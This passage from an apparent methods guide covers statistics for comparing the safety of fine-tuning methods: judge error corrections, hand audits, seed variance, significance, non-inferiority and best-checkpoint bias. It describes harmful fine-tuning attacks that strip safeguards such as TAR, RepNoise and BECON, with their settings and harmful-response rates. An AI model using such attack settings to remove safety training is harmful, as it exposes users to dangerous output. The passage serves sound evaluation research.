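The whole 4-point gap comes from the judge. Comparing the models prompt by prompt doesn't reveal this, and the paired interval of 0.8 to 7.2 points still excludes zero. With 4,000 prompts and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to 3 to 5 points. New seeds wouldn't help either if every run of A learns the same wordy style. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't expose the error, since the judge was right on 96% of the 800 answers.

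Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the exact size of the distortion. For each method, the judge's net error is

f(1 − p) − (1 − s)p

which is the share of answers wrongly labelled harmful minus the share wrongly labelled safe. The measured gap is off by the difference between the two net errors. Here A's net error is 4.5 points and B's is 0.5. If s and f were the same for both methods, the measured gap would be s − f times the true one, so it would shrink but keep its sign. A judge can therefore be fairly inaccurate and still rank two methods correctly, as long as it is equally inaccurate on both.

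Applying one correction to both methods widens the false gap between them from 4 points to 4.6. With the pooled sensitivity of 90% and false-alarm rate f of 3.5%, the corrected rates are 9.8% and 5.2%. Both rates return to 7.5% only if each method has its own value of f.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar case, in which judges marked two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Google's Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Raw marks from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that firmly excluded zero. Mistral Large's s − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

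Crayton's own data concern invented films, cities and scientists. Six models answered questions about them under six kinds of prompt, and an automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims. The scorer's overall F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.92, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. Each of those rates is based on 20 to 38 answers, and the differences among the six were not statistically significant. A matched comparison on the same 300 cases provides better evidence: the scorer found a 9.3-point difference between two prompts, while the reference labels gave a difference of 2.3 points. Another language model produced the reference labels, so the comparison shows that the two labellers' disagreement varies by prompt, but not which labeller is right.

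Beyer and colleagues compared two popular safety judges on 5.3 million answers and found biases of up to 24% that depended on which model wrote the answers. All four models were derived from Mistral 7B. Models fine-tuned from the same base, which are what a frontier plot compares, can evidently differ enough to bias a judge's results.

### Models that answer with one letter

The clearest case in fine-tuning comes from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who fine-tuned four models (Llama 1B and 8B, Qwen 4B and 8B) on five harmless datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K, Science10k, ARC (multiple-choice school science) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). For each model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings, with a small or large adapter attached to some or all of the model's linear layers.

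The 1,840 safety prompts came from four sources:

| Source | Prompts |
|---|---|
| BeaverTails-Eval, covering 14 kinds of risk | 700 |
| BeaverTails-Intent, requests that GPT-4o had classed as harmful | 500 |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 |
| XSTest, harmful part | 200 |

The main judge was Llama Guard 3, a Meta model trained to flag harmful content. The second was SORRY-Bench's own judge, which decides only whether an answer complies with the request.

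The target answer is a single letter in each ARC training example and a single word in each BoolQ example. Some models learned to answer every prompt in this format. When asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a killing, a Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard labelled the reply unsafe. Llama Guard also gave this label to many of the single-letter replies from a Qwen model trained on ARC. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think these errors occur because such exchanges are too different from Llama Guard's training data.

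The effect on the scores can be very large. For the most accurate four-billion-parameter Qwen checkpoint trained on ARC, the harmful-response rate rose from 27.0% before fine-tuning to 48.7%. For the eight-billion-parameter Qwen, it rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Much of the rise may come from Llama Guard misreading letters as harmful responses, though the published rates don't show how much. If the rates are accurate, these are among the worst cases of harmless data damaging safety. Any remedy that keeps the model writing sentences, as SafeLoRA did here, will look safer for that reason alone, so its measured benefit is also in doubt.

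A stray "C" is harmless, so relabelling the letters as safe would correct the harmful-response rate, but it wouldn't show whether the model would refuse a dangerous request put to it as a multiple-choice question. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task, to test the model in the way its users will use it. They also recommend always measuring perplexity, a score for how poorly another language model predicts a text (they used the old GPT-2). For the smaller Qwen model, checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to have higher harmful-response rates.

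### When the verdict depends on the prompts or the judge

Even when answers were coherent, whether mathematics training appeared to make the model safer or less safe depended on the choice of prompts. After training on GSM8K, the eight-billion-parameter Llama's harmful-response rate was well below its starting rate on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. An average over all 1,840 prompts mostly reflects how many prompts each source contributed.

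The two judges' scores also moved in opposite directions. As the one-billion-parameter Llama went through its five passes over Alpaca, the share of harmful answers fell while the share of compliant ones rose overall. The judges could both be right, since they measure different things. Differences between judges may be another reason why earlier studies disagreed about whether longer training makes models more harmful. The two judges' scores agreed better for larger models, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues speculate that smaller models' answers are less coherent and so harder to judge.

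Correcting for judge error cannot remove this kind of disagreement, because s and f have no meaning until someone decides whether "harmful" means complying with a request or giving dangerous content.

### Auditing the judge by hand

An audit of the judge begins with a written definition of a harmful answer, including how to label answers that lecture the user and then help anyway. The tester draws answers at random from each method, preferably from several of its training runs, and uses the same prompts for every method. Readers label the answers without knowing which method wrote them or what the judge decided. They need a third label for incoherent answers, since labeling those "harmful" or "safe" would hide the incoherence.

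Chang and colleagues' audit of WildGuard is a good example of how to check a judge. Two of them independently labelled 1,200 answers from 15 models and settled their 227 disagreements before looking at WildGuard's labels. WildGuard was right on 88% of answers, short of the 90% they had predicted. Its accuracy ranged from 78% to 95% across the models, but the estimates for individual models were too imprecise to show that its accuracy differed between them. On the jailbreak prompts, it caught at least 90% of the real non-refusals, and most of its errors were refusals that it labelled as non-refusals.

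The 88% is a weighted figure. The researchers deliberately drew 40% of the sample from answers on which WildGuard and a second judge disagreed, because errors are easiest to find there. Without weights, WildGuard's accuracy was 76%. An audit may oversample hard cases, but the tester then has to weight each answer by the number of answers it represents.

Sample quality matters more than judge quality. In the simulations of *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), intervals based on random human checks stayed valid when the judges were biased, shared the same errors or all failed on the same answers. Bad judges only increased the number of human checks needed.

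A coherence check should cover every answer, not just the audited ones. Chang and colleagues used simple rules to catch repetition and echoes of the prompt, and excluded incoherent answers from their rates. This is reasonable if there are few. If one method produces many, the two methods are compared on different prompts, so a paper should also report the share of incoherent answers for each method.

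A second judge costs little to run and is useful mainly for flagging possible errors. When WildGuard and the second judge, Qwen3Guard, agreed, they were right 91% to 95% of the time. When they disagreed, WildGuard was right in about 40% of cases and Qwen3Guard in about 60%. If switching judges reverses the order of two methods, it is worth reading the answers on which the judges disagree. If the order stays the same, both judges may still be making the same mistake. The GSM8K example shows why results for each set of prompts belong in separate columns.

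Human labels also contain errors, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these errors carry over into the judge's estimated error rates. In a second audit by Chang and colleagues, the two readers disagreed 28 times over whether an answer was a refusal or harmless compliance, and the same reader chose "refusal" in 27 of those cases. Two readers can therefore differ consistently in their standards, and labelling more answers would not average out that difference.

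### What the correction costs

The tester knows s and f only from the hand-labelled sample, so the interval for a corrected rate has to be wider. Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

[q(1 − q)/N + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and harmful answers in the hand-labelled sample. The first term is the familiar one for the choice of prompts. The second and third come from not knowing f and s exactly, and the denominator enlarges all three.

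Suppose readers label another 200 of method A's answers, to new prompts from the same pool, and find 15 harmful and 185 safe. The corrected rate is 7.5%, with a standard error of 2.8 points, against 1.6 for the uncorrected rate. The interval runs from about 2% to 13%. But the 200 hand labels alone also give 7.5%, with a standard error of only 1.9 points, so here the tester would do better to ignore the judge.

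The correction wastes information because it uses the labelled answers only to estimate s and f, and ignores how many of them were harmful. Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, uses that too. Its refined version, PPI++, estimates the rate as

hand-labelled rate + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's rate on the labelled ones)

Setting λ = 0 gives the hand-labelled rate alone, and setting λ = 1 gives the original form of the method. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest variance. The table shows the results of applying the published variance formulas to method A.

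| Estimate | Centre | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 400 answers | 12% | 1.6 |
| Corrected with s and f | 7.5% | 2.8 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 7.5% | 2.4 |
| Hand labels alone, 200 answers | 7.5% | 1.9 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 7.5% | 1.5 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the older correction with s and f. Lee and colleagues accept that their correction can be noisier, but defend it for cases where the hand-labelled answers come from a different mix than the test, say one with more harmful answers. Prediction-powered inference is then biased, but their correction is not, provided that s and f stay the same.

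For comparing fine-tuning methods, Chen, Lu and colleagues have the better case. A tester can draw the labelled answers at random from the test itself, which makes their mix representative. But the assumption that s and f carry over from one model to another fails when methods change how a model writes. Fiedler also prefers PPI++ with separate labels for each model, though it cannot fully correct for a very poor judge. In the biology test, PPI++ got the direction right but estimated a lead of 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval missed the true value.

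Arawjo (2026) is the strictest, arguing in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that researchers should correct for the judge's errors however well it agrees with people. In one simulation with a strongly biased judge, Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.81, often called almost perfect, yet about 37% of tests on the raw labels found a difference that didn't exist. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals for samples below 100, whereas Fiedler uses the bootstrap throughout. Arawjo's advice is safer for small audits, where bootstrap intervals are too narrow.

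Arawjo recommends at least 30 hand labels per method, with an absolute floor of 15, while Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100. Thirty is too few for safe models. The judge errs on 2% of B's answers, so a random sample of 30 would more often than not contain no errors. The correction would then be zero, and the interval would be too narrow. When the judge and the hand labels agree perfectly, Arawjo recommends adding two invented answers per method, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing them.

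Crayton's results show how imprecise a small audit can be. For one pair of prompts, a correction based on 48 labelled answers per prompt gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −15 to 20. Relabelling both answers in all 300 matched cases gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2 to 12. Relabelling every answer to compare two finished models on a 400-prompt test means reading 800 answers, which is less work than Chang and colleagues' first audit. This isn't practical for a frontier with 60 runs and 24,000 answers, so PPI++ is worth using there.

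When a judge labels no answers harmful, the correction gives a zero or negative rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on judges of automated transaction agents, argues that such a result puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. An audit that measures the judge's sensitivity makes a limit possible. After 300 prompts with no answer labelled harmful, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for a perfect judge and 2% for one that catches half of the harmful answers.

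## Testing whether one method is safer than another

Suppose the laboratory in the running example trains methods A and B five times each and puts the same 400 prompts to all ten models. Seed 1 gives the two checkpoints compared so far. The harmful-response rates, in percent, are:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 12 | 7 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 2.9 |
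| Method B | 8 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 2.7 |

B has the lower average, but its worst run is no safer than an average run of A. Before testing anything, the laboratory has to decide which feature of the runs to compare.

### The average run, a bad run or the worst run

Most papers compare averages, which suits a reader who will use a method many times or wants to know whether it works at all. A company that trains once cares more about the chance of an unacceptable run. If the company won't ship a model with a rate above 13%, one of A's five runs fails and none of B's do. But five runs are too few for a precise estimate of the share that fail. The Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.5% to 72% for A and 0% to 52% for B. With five runs per method, only a very large difference, such as four failures against none, would be significant.

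Assuming that results follow a bell curve lets us conclude more from the same runs. With five runs, we can then be 95% confident that at least 90% of all runs fall below the mean plus 3.4 standard deviations. This limit is 21% for A and 16% for B. The assumption is risky because some methods produce a few runs that are much worse than the rest.

A claim that a safeguard resists attack concerns the worst run. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% sure that the worst run seen is worse than 90% of all the runs the setting could produce. One run falls among the safest 90% with probability 0.9, and R independent runs all do so with probability 0.9^R. This probability first drops below 5% at R = 29, so the tester needs 29 runs. With five runs, the tester can be only 41% sure, and with three runs 27%. By the same calculation, if 29 runs all stay under the company's limit, the company can be 95% confident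 that fewer than 10% of all possible runs would exceed it.

The 29 runs must be random draws from one setting, but attackers also choose the setting. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) tested TAR against up to 26 attacks that differed in learning rate, optimizer, batch size and data, including some added after they broke earlier versions of TAR. These attacks cover more settings than 26 seeds of one attack would, but the worst result among hand-picked attacks does not correspond to any percentile. It also can't be compared with the worst result in a paper that picked other attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses the comparison problem by running the same nine attacks on 21 models. A good test of resistance would search for the most damaging settings and then repeat those with many seeds.

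### Comparing averages

In a comparison of averages, each training run counts as one observation. The tester gives every run the same prompts, calculates one rate per run and compares only those rates.

The multiplier 1.96 is too small here because it applies only when the standard deviation between runs is known. When the standard deviation is estimated from the same few runs, the multiplier comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the error in that estimate. The t multiplier is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three and 2.8 for five. Using it gives A's average of 11% an interval from 7.4% to 14.6%.

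The usual test for a difference between two methods is Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both vary equally between runs. The standard error of the difference is √(a + b), where a and b are the values of s²/R for methods A and B, and s is each method's standard deviation across its R runs. Here the standard error is 1.8 points. Welch's formula gives a multiplier of 2.3, so the interval for the 4-point gap runs from −0.1 to 8.1 points.

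That interval describes new seeds tested on the same 400 prompts. To cover new prompts as well, the tester adds the variance V that comes from the choice of prompts, as *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a paper on detecting deepfake videos, does for the people in its test set:

SE² = V + a + b

degrees of freedom = (V + a + b)² / ((a² + b²)/(R − 1))

The degrees of freedom determine the multiplier, which is larger when there are fewer of them. V comes from averaging each prompt's results over each method's runs, taking the difference between the two methods for each prompt, and bootstrapping the prompts. If V is 1.0 squared point, the interval widens to −0.4 to 8.4 points. This is slightly too wide because V and the spread between runs both include the noise specific to single prompts in single runs. Five runs per method therefore do not settle whether B is safer, although it looked safer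 by 4 points both in the original runs and on average.

### When to pair the seeds

Both methods used seeds 1 to 5, so the laboratory could subtract B's rate from A's for each seed and calculate a t-interval from the five differences. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of small image and text classifiers, also recommends pairing runs by seed, but with bootstrap intervals and permutation tests rather than t-tests alone. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, treat runs of different algorithms as unpaired.

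For most fine-tuning methods, an unpaired test is the better default. If method B mixes safety examples into the training data, seed 3 produces a different order of examples than it does for method A, and the two runs share little besides the seed number. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) makes the same point about its own runs, but still matches four seeds across its settings to avoid comparing arbitrary sets of seeds.

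Pairing can also widen the interval, because it leaves fewer degrees of freedom and so requires a larger t multiplier. Five differences have four degrees of freedom, while two separate groups of five have about eight. Pairing therefore narrows the interval only if the correlation between matched runs is above about 0.3 with five seeds, or 0.6 with three. In the example the correlation is 0.16, and the paired interval, −0.6 to 8.6 points, is wider than the unpaired one for the same prompts.

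Pairing makes sense when two models share a source of randomness. SafeLoRA edits a finished LoRA adapter, so each SafeLoRA model pairs naturally with the LoRA run it came from. Applying two methods to each of several starting models also produces natural pairs.

The benefit can be large. Sellam and colleagues continued training each of their 25 copies of BERT on sentences with swapped gendered pronouns, to weaken its association of occupations with gender. A score for this bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before this training and from 0 to 0.4 after it. The ranges overlap, but the score fell in most copies, by 0.16 on average. The p-value, the probability of an improvement at least this large if the training had no effect, was 0.001.

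### The error of pooling all answers

The data for A and B are inconclusive when each run counts as a single observation, but they look conclusive if every answer counts as one. Five runs on 400 prompts give 2,000 answers per method. Putting N = 2,000 into the standard error formula for a rate gives a standard error of 0.9 points for the difference, an interval from 2.2 to 5.8 points and a p-value of about 1 in 100,000.

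The calculation treats the 2,000 answers as independent, although they come from only five seeds. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to one prompt, and the same warning applies to answers from one run. Clustering the answers by prompt doesn't solve the problem, because it still treats the runs as fixed.

Suppose two equally safe methods both have the variances estimated earlier for method C, with five runs each on 400 prompts. Even if the effect of the choice of prompts cancels completely, the pooled test will give a significant result in about 31% of experiments instead of 5%. With 4,000 prompts, the figure rises to about 74%, because the extra prompts shrink the calculated standard error but hardly change the real error, which comes mostly from the seeds.

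### Resampling runs and prompts together

The two-level bootstrap is an alternative to the t-interval that handles both sources of error at once. In Sellam and colleagues' version, the Multi-Bootstrap, the scores form a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each run. A computer draws rows at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original table, then does the same with the columns. It averages the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet. The spread of these averages over a thousand or more repetitions gives the interval. To compare two methods, the computer uses the same drawn prompts for both, and the same drawn seeds only if the design is truly paired.

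Resampling only the seeds or only the test items makes a result look more certain than it is. Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 copies of BERT on the swapped pronouns from the beginning, and these had a bias score 0.064 lower than the copies treated afterwards. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, resampling only the test items gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), on models trained with long-term records of individual people, reports a similar pattern with five seeds. When its bootstrap averaged the seeds first and resampled only the participants, the interval for one effect excluded zero (0.0004 to 0.0075). When it resampled the seeds too, the interval ran from −0.0031 to 0.0128, and the paper reports no effect.

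The proof behind the Multi-Bootstrap assumes large numbers of both seeds and test items, so it doesn't guarantee that the method works with three seeds. Resampling R runs gives, on average, only (R − 1)/R of the correct variance, which is two thirds for three runs. Unlike the t distribution, the bootstrap also makes no allowance for uncertainty in that variance. When seeds are the main source of error, a normal approximation puts the false-positive rate at about 18% with three runs per method and 12% with five. Drawing more resamples doesn't help, because five scores can form only 126 different resamples.

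Colas and colleagues compared six tests on artificial scores and on 192 runs each of two reinforcement-learning algorithms. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs; *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) had set the minimum at 20. Welch's test did best, but its false-positive rate was sometimes near 10% when one method's scores were strongly skewed. For doubtful cases, they suggest requiring a p-value below 0.01.

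Tests based on ranks or on reshuffling the labels don't assume a bell curve, but they can't give small p-values when there are few runs. With five matched seeds, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, even if one method wins every time. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026), on fine-tuning across several data owners, chose a paired t-test for this reason and fixed the choice before its main experiments. With unmatched runs, a permutation test compares the observed gap with the gaps from every possible way of dividing the runs into two groups. Three runs per method allow only 20 divisions and a smallest p-value of 0.1. Five runs allow 252 divisions and a smallest p-value of 0.008, which makes the test usable. Colas and colleagues report too many false positives for permutation tests with very few runs. An exact test on three runs per method can't produce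 any false positives at the 5% level, so their implementation is probably at fault.

### A model with run and prompt effects

A mixed-effects model uses every answer without pretending that the answers are independent. A typical one is

log-odds of a harmful answer = baseline + method + run + prompt + prompt-by-method

The log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a harmful answer. The aim is to estimate the method effect. The model treats the other effects as random draws from bell curves and estimates each curve's width. The prompt-by-method term allows some prompts to be harder for A and others for B. The model can handle missing answers, unequal numbers of runs and several starting models at once, which is awkward to do with simple averages.

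With three runs for each of two methods, a model with a run term has to estimate the variance between runs from only six values. Suppose the true variance between runs equals the variance that a finite set of prompts adds to their scores. The standard estimate of the run variance is then zero or negative about a quarter of the time with three runs per method, and one time in seven with five. When this happens, software sets the estimate to zero, which removes the run term and reduces the analysis to the pooled test, so the interval is far too narrow.

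A Bayesian version can prevent this by starting from a plausible range for the spread between runs, perhaps taken from earlier experiments. With so few runs, the result depends partly on the range chosen, and a paper should show how much. Arawjo notes in passing that such models are hard to fit to small samples. For three to five runs per method, Welch's interval with the prompt variance added is simpler and easier to check. The mixed model becomes more useful when many settings can share one estimate of the spread between runs.

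### RepNoise against BECON

A comparison published in November 2026 shows how much these choices matter. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes BECON, which prepares a model before release so that later training on harmful examples progresses slowly. BECON flattens the harmful training objective around the released weights, so each training step has little slope to follow. It also distorts the curvature there, which makes the remaining progress less efficient.

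They attacked Llama-2-7B models protected by BECON, RepNoise or TAR, training them with LoRA on harmful examples alone. A classifier then judged the answers to 699 malicious questions. To save computing, the main results use one seed. RepNoise had the lower harmful-response rate after 20 passes through the data, and also at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the usual one. The team repeated both methods in these two settings, for three seeds in all:

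| Attack and method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes, RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| 20 passes, BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| High learning rate, RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| High learning rate, BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

Two standard calculations on the same experiment give opposite answers, each with apparent near-certainty. After 20 passes, RepNoise is ahead by 11.7 points on seed 1. With 699 prompts, the standard error of that gap is about 2.2 points even without pairing, so a test over prompts would favour RepNoise with high confidence. Averaged over the three seeds, however, BECON is ahead by 6.8 points. Pooling all the answers gives an interval of roughly 4 to 9.5 points in BECON's favour and a p-value near one in a million.

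Welch's test gives a much weaker result. The standard error over runs is √(14.84²/3 + 1.66²/3), or 8.6 points. Almost all of it comes from RepNoise, so the test has only about two degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 4.2. The interval is 6.8 ± 36 points, from 29 points in RepNoise's favour to 43 in BECON's. The extra seeds show that the original ranking was unreliable, but they don't establish the opposite ranking. A bootstrap over the same runs would give a falsely precise interval of about −10 to 19 points, less than half as wide.

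Nguyen and colleagues also repeated settings selectively. RepNoise had the lower rate in four of the 12 settings in their main results. They repeated two of those four and none of the eight in which BECON was ahead, though some of BECON's wins might also have changed with new seeds. Seed 1 favors RepNoise in the repeated settings, because they were chosen for RepNoise's good results with that seed. With seeds 2 and 3 alone, BECON leads by 16 points after 20 passes, but two runs per method are far too few for a useful interval.

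The difference in stability needs a separate test. The usual F-test compares the two variances. After 20 passes, RepNoise's variance is 80 times BECON's, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.025. At the high learning rate, the p-value is 0.003. But the F-test is very sensitive to departures from a normal distribution. The Brown–Forsythe test, which compares typical distances from each group's median, is more robust and gives p-values of 0.24 and 0.32. It has little power with three runs, so these results neither confirm nor refute the difference.

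Other evidence supports the instability. Using only 699 prompts can explain a standard deviation of at most 1.8 points for RepNoise, far below 15 or 20. Qi, Wei and colleagues had also seen RepNoise's protection disappear in the worst of their repeats. We can therefore be fairly confident that RepNoise is erratic under these attacks, but much less confident that it is worse on average.

The verdict also depends on whether we compare average or worst runs. At the high learning rate, the two averages are nearly equal, but the worst RepNoise run is 12 points more harmful than the worst BECON run. An attacker with several tries would therefore do better against RepNoise. This difference matters little if the attacker can also train for longer, because after 100 passes the harmfulness rate is 55.8% with RepNoise and 52.5% with BECON. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning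 but does not prevent it.

### How large a difference the test can find

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. The next table gives the power of Welch's test at the 5% level, from simulations by Colas and colleagues. They assumed that each method's results follow a bell curve of the same width, and measured the gap between methods in standard deviations between runs. In the running example that standard deviation is 3 points, so the columns correspond to true gaps of 1.5, 3 and 6 points.

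| Runs per method | Gap of 0.5 standard deviations | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | over 99% |

With three runs per method, a real 3-point improvement would go undetected in nearly nine experiments out of ten. The improvement would have to be about 9 points to be detected 80% of the time. Sampling error from the prompts makes detection even less likely.

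The number of runs to plan depends on an estimate of the standard deviation, and estimates from small pilots are often poor. *How Many Random Seeds?* warns that this leads researchers to plan too few runs. In about 40% of three-run pilots, the estimated variance is less than half the true variance, so the planned number of runs is less than half of what is needed. It is safer to plan from the upper part of the pilot's confidence interval for the standard deviation, or from an estimate pooled over several settings.

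Calculating power after the experiment from the observed gap adds nothing, because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, a small observed effect always yields low power and a large one high power. The confidence interval already contains that information in percentage points, which a reader can use.

### Many comparisons

If no method is better than another, testing 20 differences at the 5% level will produce one false positive on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It sorts the m p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

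Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to published MMLU scores for nine chat models, which give 36 pairwise comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o, though all three were significant at the 5% level without it. Only total scores were available, so Chandrahas couldn't compare the models question by question, which might have shown more significant differences. MMLU has 14,042 questions, far more than any common set of harmful prompts.

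Corrections widen the intervals a lot when there are few runs. With five runs per method and four comparisons, the Bonferroni correction raises the multiplier from 2.3 to 3.2, which makes each interval about 40% wider. For comparisons on shared test items, Arawjo found less conservative corrections, such as the Romano–Wolf procedure, which uses resampling to account for the correlation between comparisons. Arawjo recommends it only for 30 or more items. When the runs are the observations, hardly any experiment has 30, so Holm's method is the better choice.

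The number of comparisons to correct for depends on the claim. "Our method is safer than at least one of the four baselines" needs a correction because any of the four tests could succeed by chance, while "our method is safer than all four" needs none because all four tests have to succeed. A paper that tries three judges, five prompt sets and four baselines has made 60 comparisons, even if it discusses only the one significant result. Researchers can avoid most of the correction by naming one main comparison before they see the results.

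### Showing that safety was not lost

Many papers on fine-tuning report a gain in skill and no significant change in safety, but with few runs this is weak evidence that safety was unaffected. At the high learning rate, Nguyen and colleagues call RepNoise and BECON comparable because their averages differ by only 0.75 points, but the Welch interval for the difference extends about 50 points in each direction. A noisy experiment makes any two methods look comparable by this standard, so a team with a harmful method would have an incentive to run fewer seeds.

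A claim of no safety loss needs a non-inferiority test. Researchers choose a margin, the largest loss of safety they would accept. The null hypothesis is that the new method's loss is at least that large, so they must show that it is smaller. They can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the upper end of the 90% interval for the increase in harmful responses is below the margin. A 90% interval is enough because only errors in one direction matter. An equivalence test checks both directions and requires the whole 90% interval to lie between minus and plus the margin.

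Even at the worst end of the wider 95% interval, method B is only 0.4 points less safe than method A. The laboratory can therefore say that switching to B lowers safety by less than 1 point, if at all, although it can't yet say by the two-sided test that B is safer. If B also saves training time, this result may be enough to justify switching.

In the DACE experiments, DACE and MAGIC had almost the same three-seed average on the harmless half of XSTest. The 90% interval for the difference extends about 0.8 points to each side, so the methods are equivalent within a 1-point margin on these prompts. A claim about harmless requests in general would also have to account for variance between prompts. The comparison of RepNoise and BECON also found a difference of less than one point from three seeds, but it cannot rule out a large difference.

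Showing that one method is no less safe than another can take more runs than detecting a large improvement. If two methods are equally safe and their runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, it takes about 28 runs per method to have an 80% chance of showing that one is less than 2 points worse than the other (non-inferiority). Showing that they differ by less than 2 points in either direction (equivalence) takes about 39. Neither figure includes error from the prompts.

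Researchers often claim that a fine-tuned model is as safe as the model it started from. The starting model is one fixed checkpoint, so only the fine-tuned runs add seed variance, which roughly halves the variance of the comparison. The non-inferiority test then needs about 14 runs instead of 28 per method, plus a few more to allow for estimating the standard deviation. When the baseline is a rival method with only one published score, Sellam and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the new method alone and showing where the published score falls, because the rival's variance can't be estimated from one score.

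The margin should be based on the intended use and fixed before the test. Two percentage points may be reasonable when 10% of answers are harmful, but the same margin would allow a harmful-answer rate of 1% to triple to 3%. A judge that catches half of the harmful answers and raises no false alarms would make a true 4-point increase in that rate appear as 2 points. In a test for differences, such a judge mostly hides real improvements, but in a non-inferiority test it makes an unsafe method more likely to pass.

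## Bias from reporting the best checkpoint

The tests above assume that nobody looked at the scores before deciding which checkpoints to compare. But a team usually trains a method with several settings, saves several checkpoints from each run and reports the one that did best. That checkpoint's score is too good on average, even if every measurement was unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for business decisions, and many papers call it the winner's curse.

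### How far the lowest rate falls below the truth

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true harmful-response rate of 12%, and a 400-prompt test measures each with a standard error (SE) of 1.6 points. The checkpoints then differ in measured rate only because of sampling error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the 20 measured rates is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true rate, so a team that reports its best checkpoint will report about 9%. For K checkpoints, the expected underestimate is κ × SE, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution.

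| Checkpoints tried | κ | Bonus in points, independent errors | Bonus, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Reporting the best checkpoint inflates the safety score more for the method with more tries. If a team tries 20 checkpoints of its own method and four of an equally safe rival, its own will look more than a point safer on average. If it runs the rival only once, with default settings, the expected gap is 3 points, which is most of the 4-point gap between methods A and B in the running example.

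The last column is more realistic because all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, and an easy set of prompts lowers every rate alike without affecting which is lowest. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows that such shared errors drop out of the bias on average. Only the errors specific to each checkpoint contribute, so a correlation of ρ between the checkpoints' errors multiplies the bonus by √(1 − ρ). In tests by Chang and colleagues, models post-trained from one base model failed on nearly the same prompts, but decoding noise lowers the correlation between their answers to just under 0.5 when each model answers each prompt once.

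Real differences between checkpoints also reduce this upward bias, though slowly. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their table, when three options are equally good, the one with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 standard errors on average. The shortfall is still 0.54 when the true values are one standard error apart, and drops to 0.07 when they are three apart.

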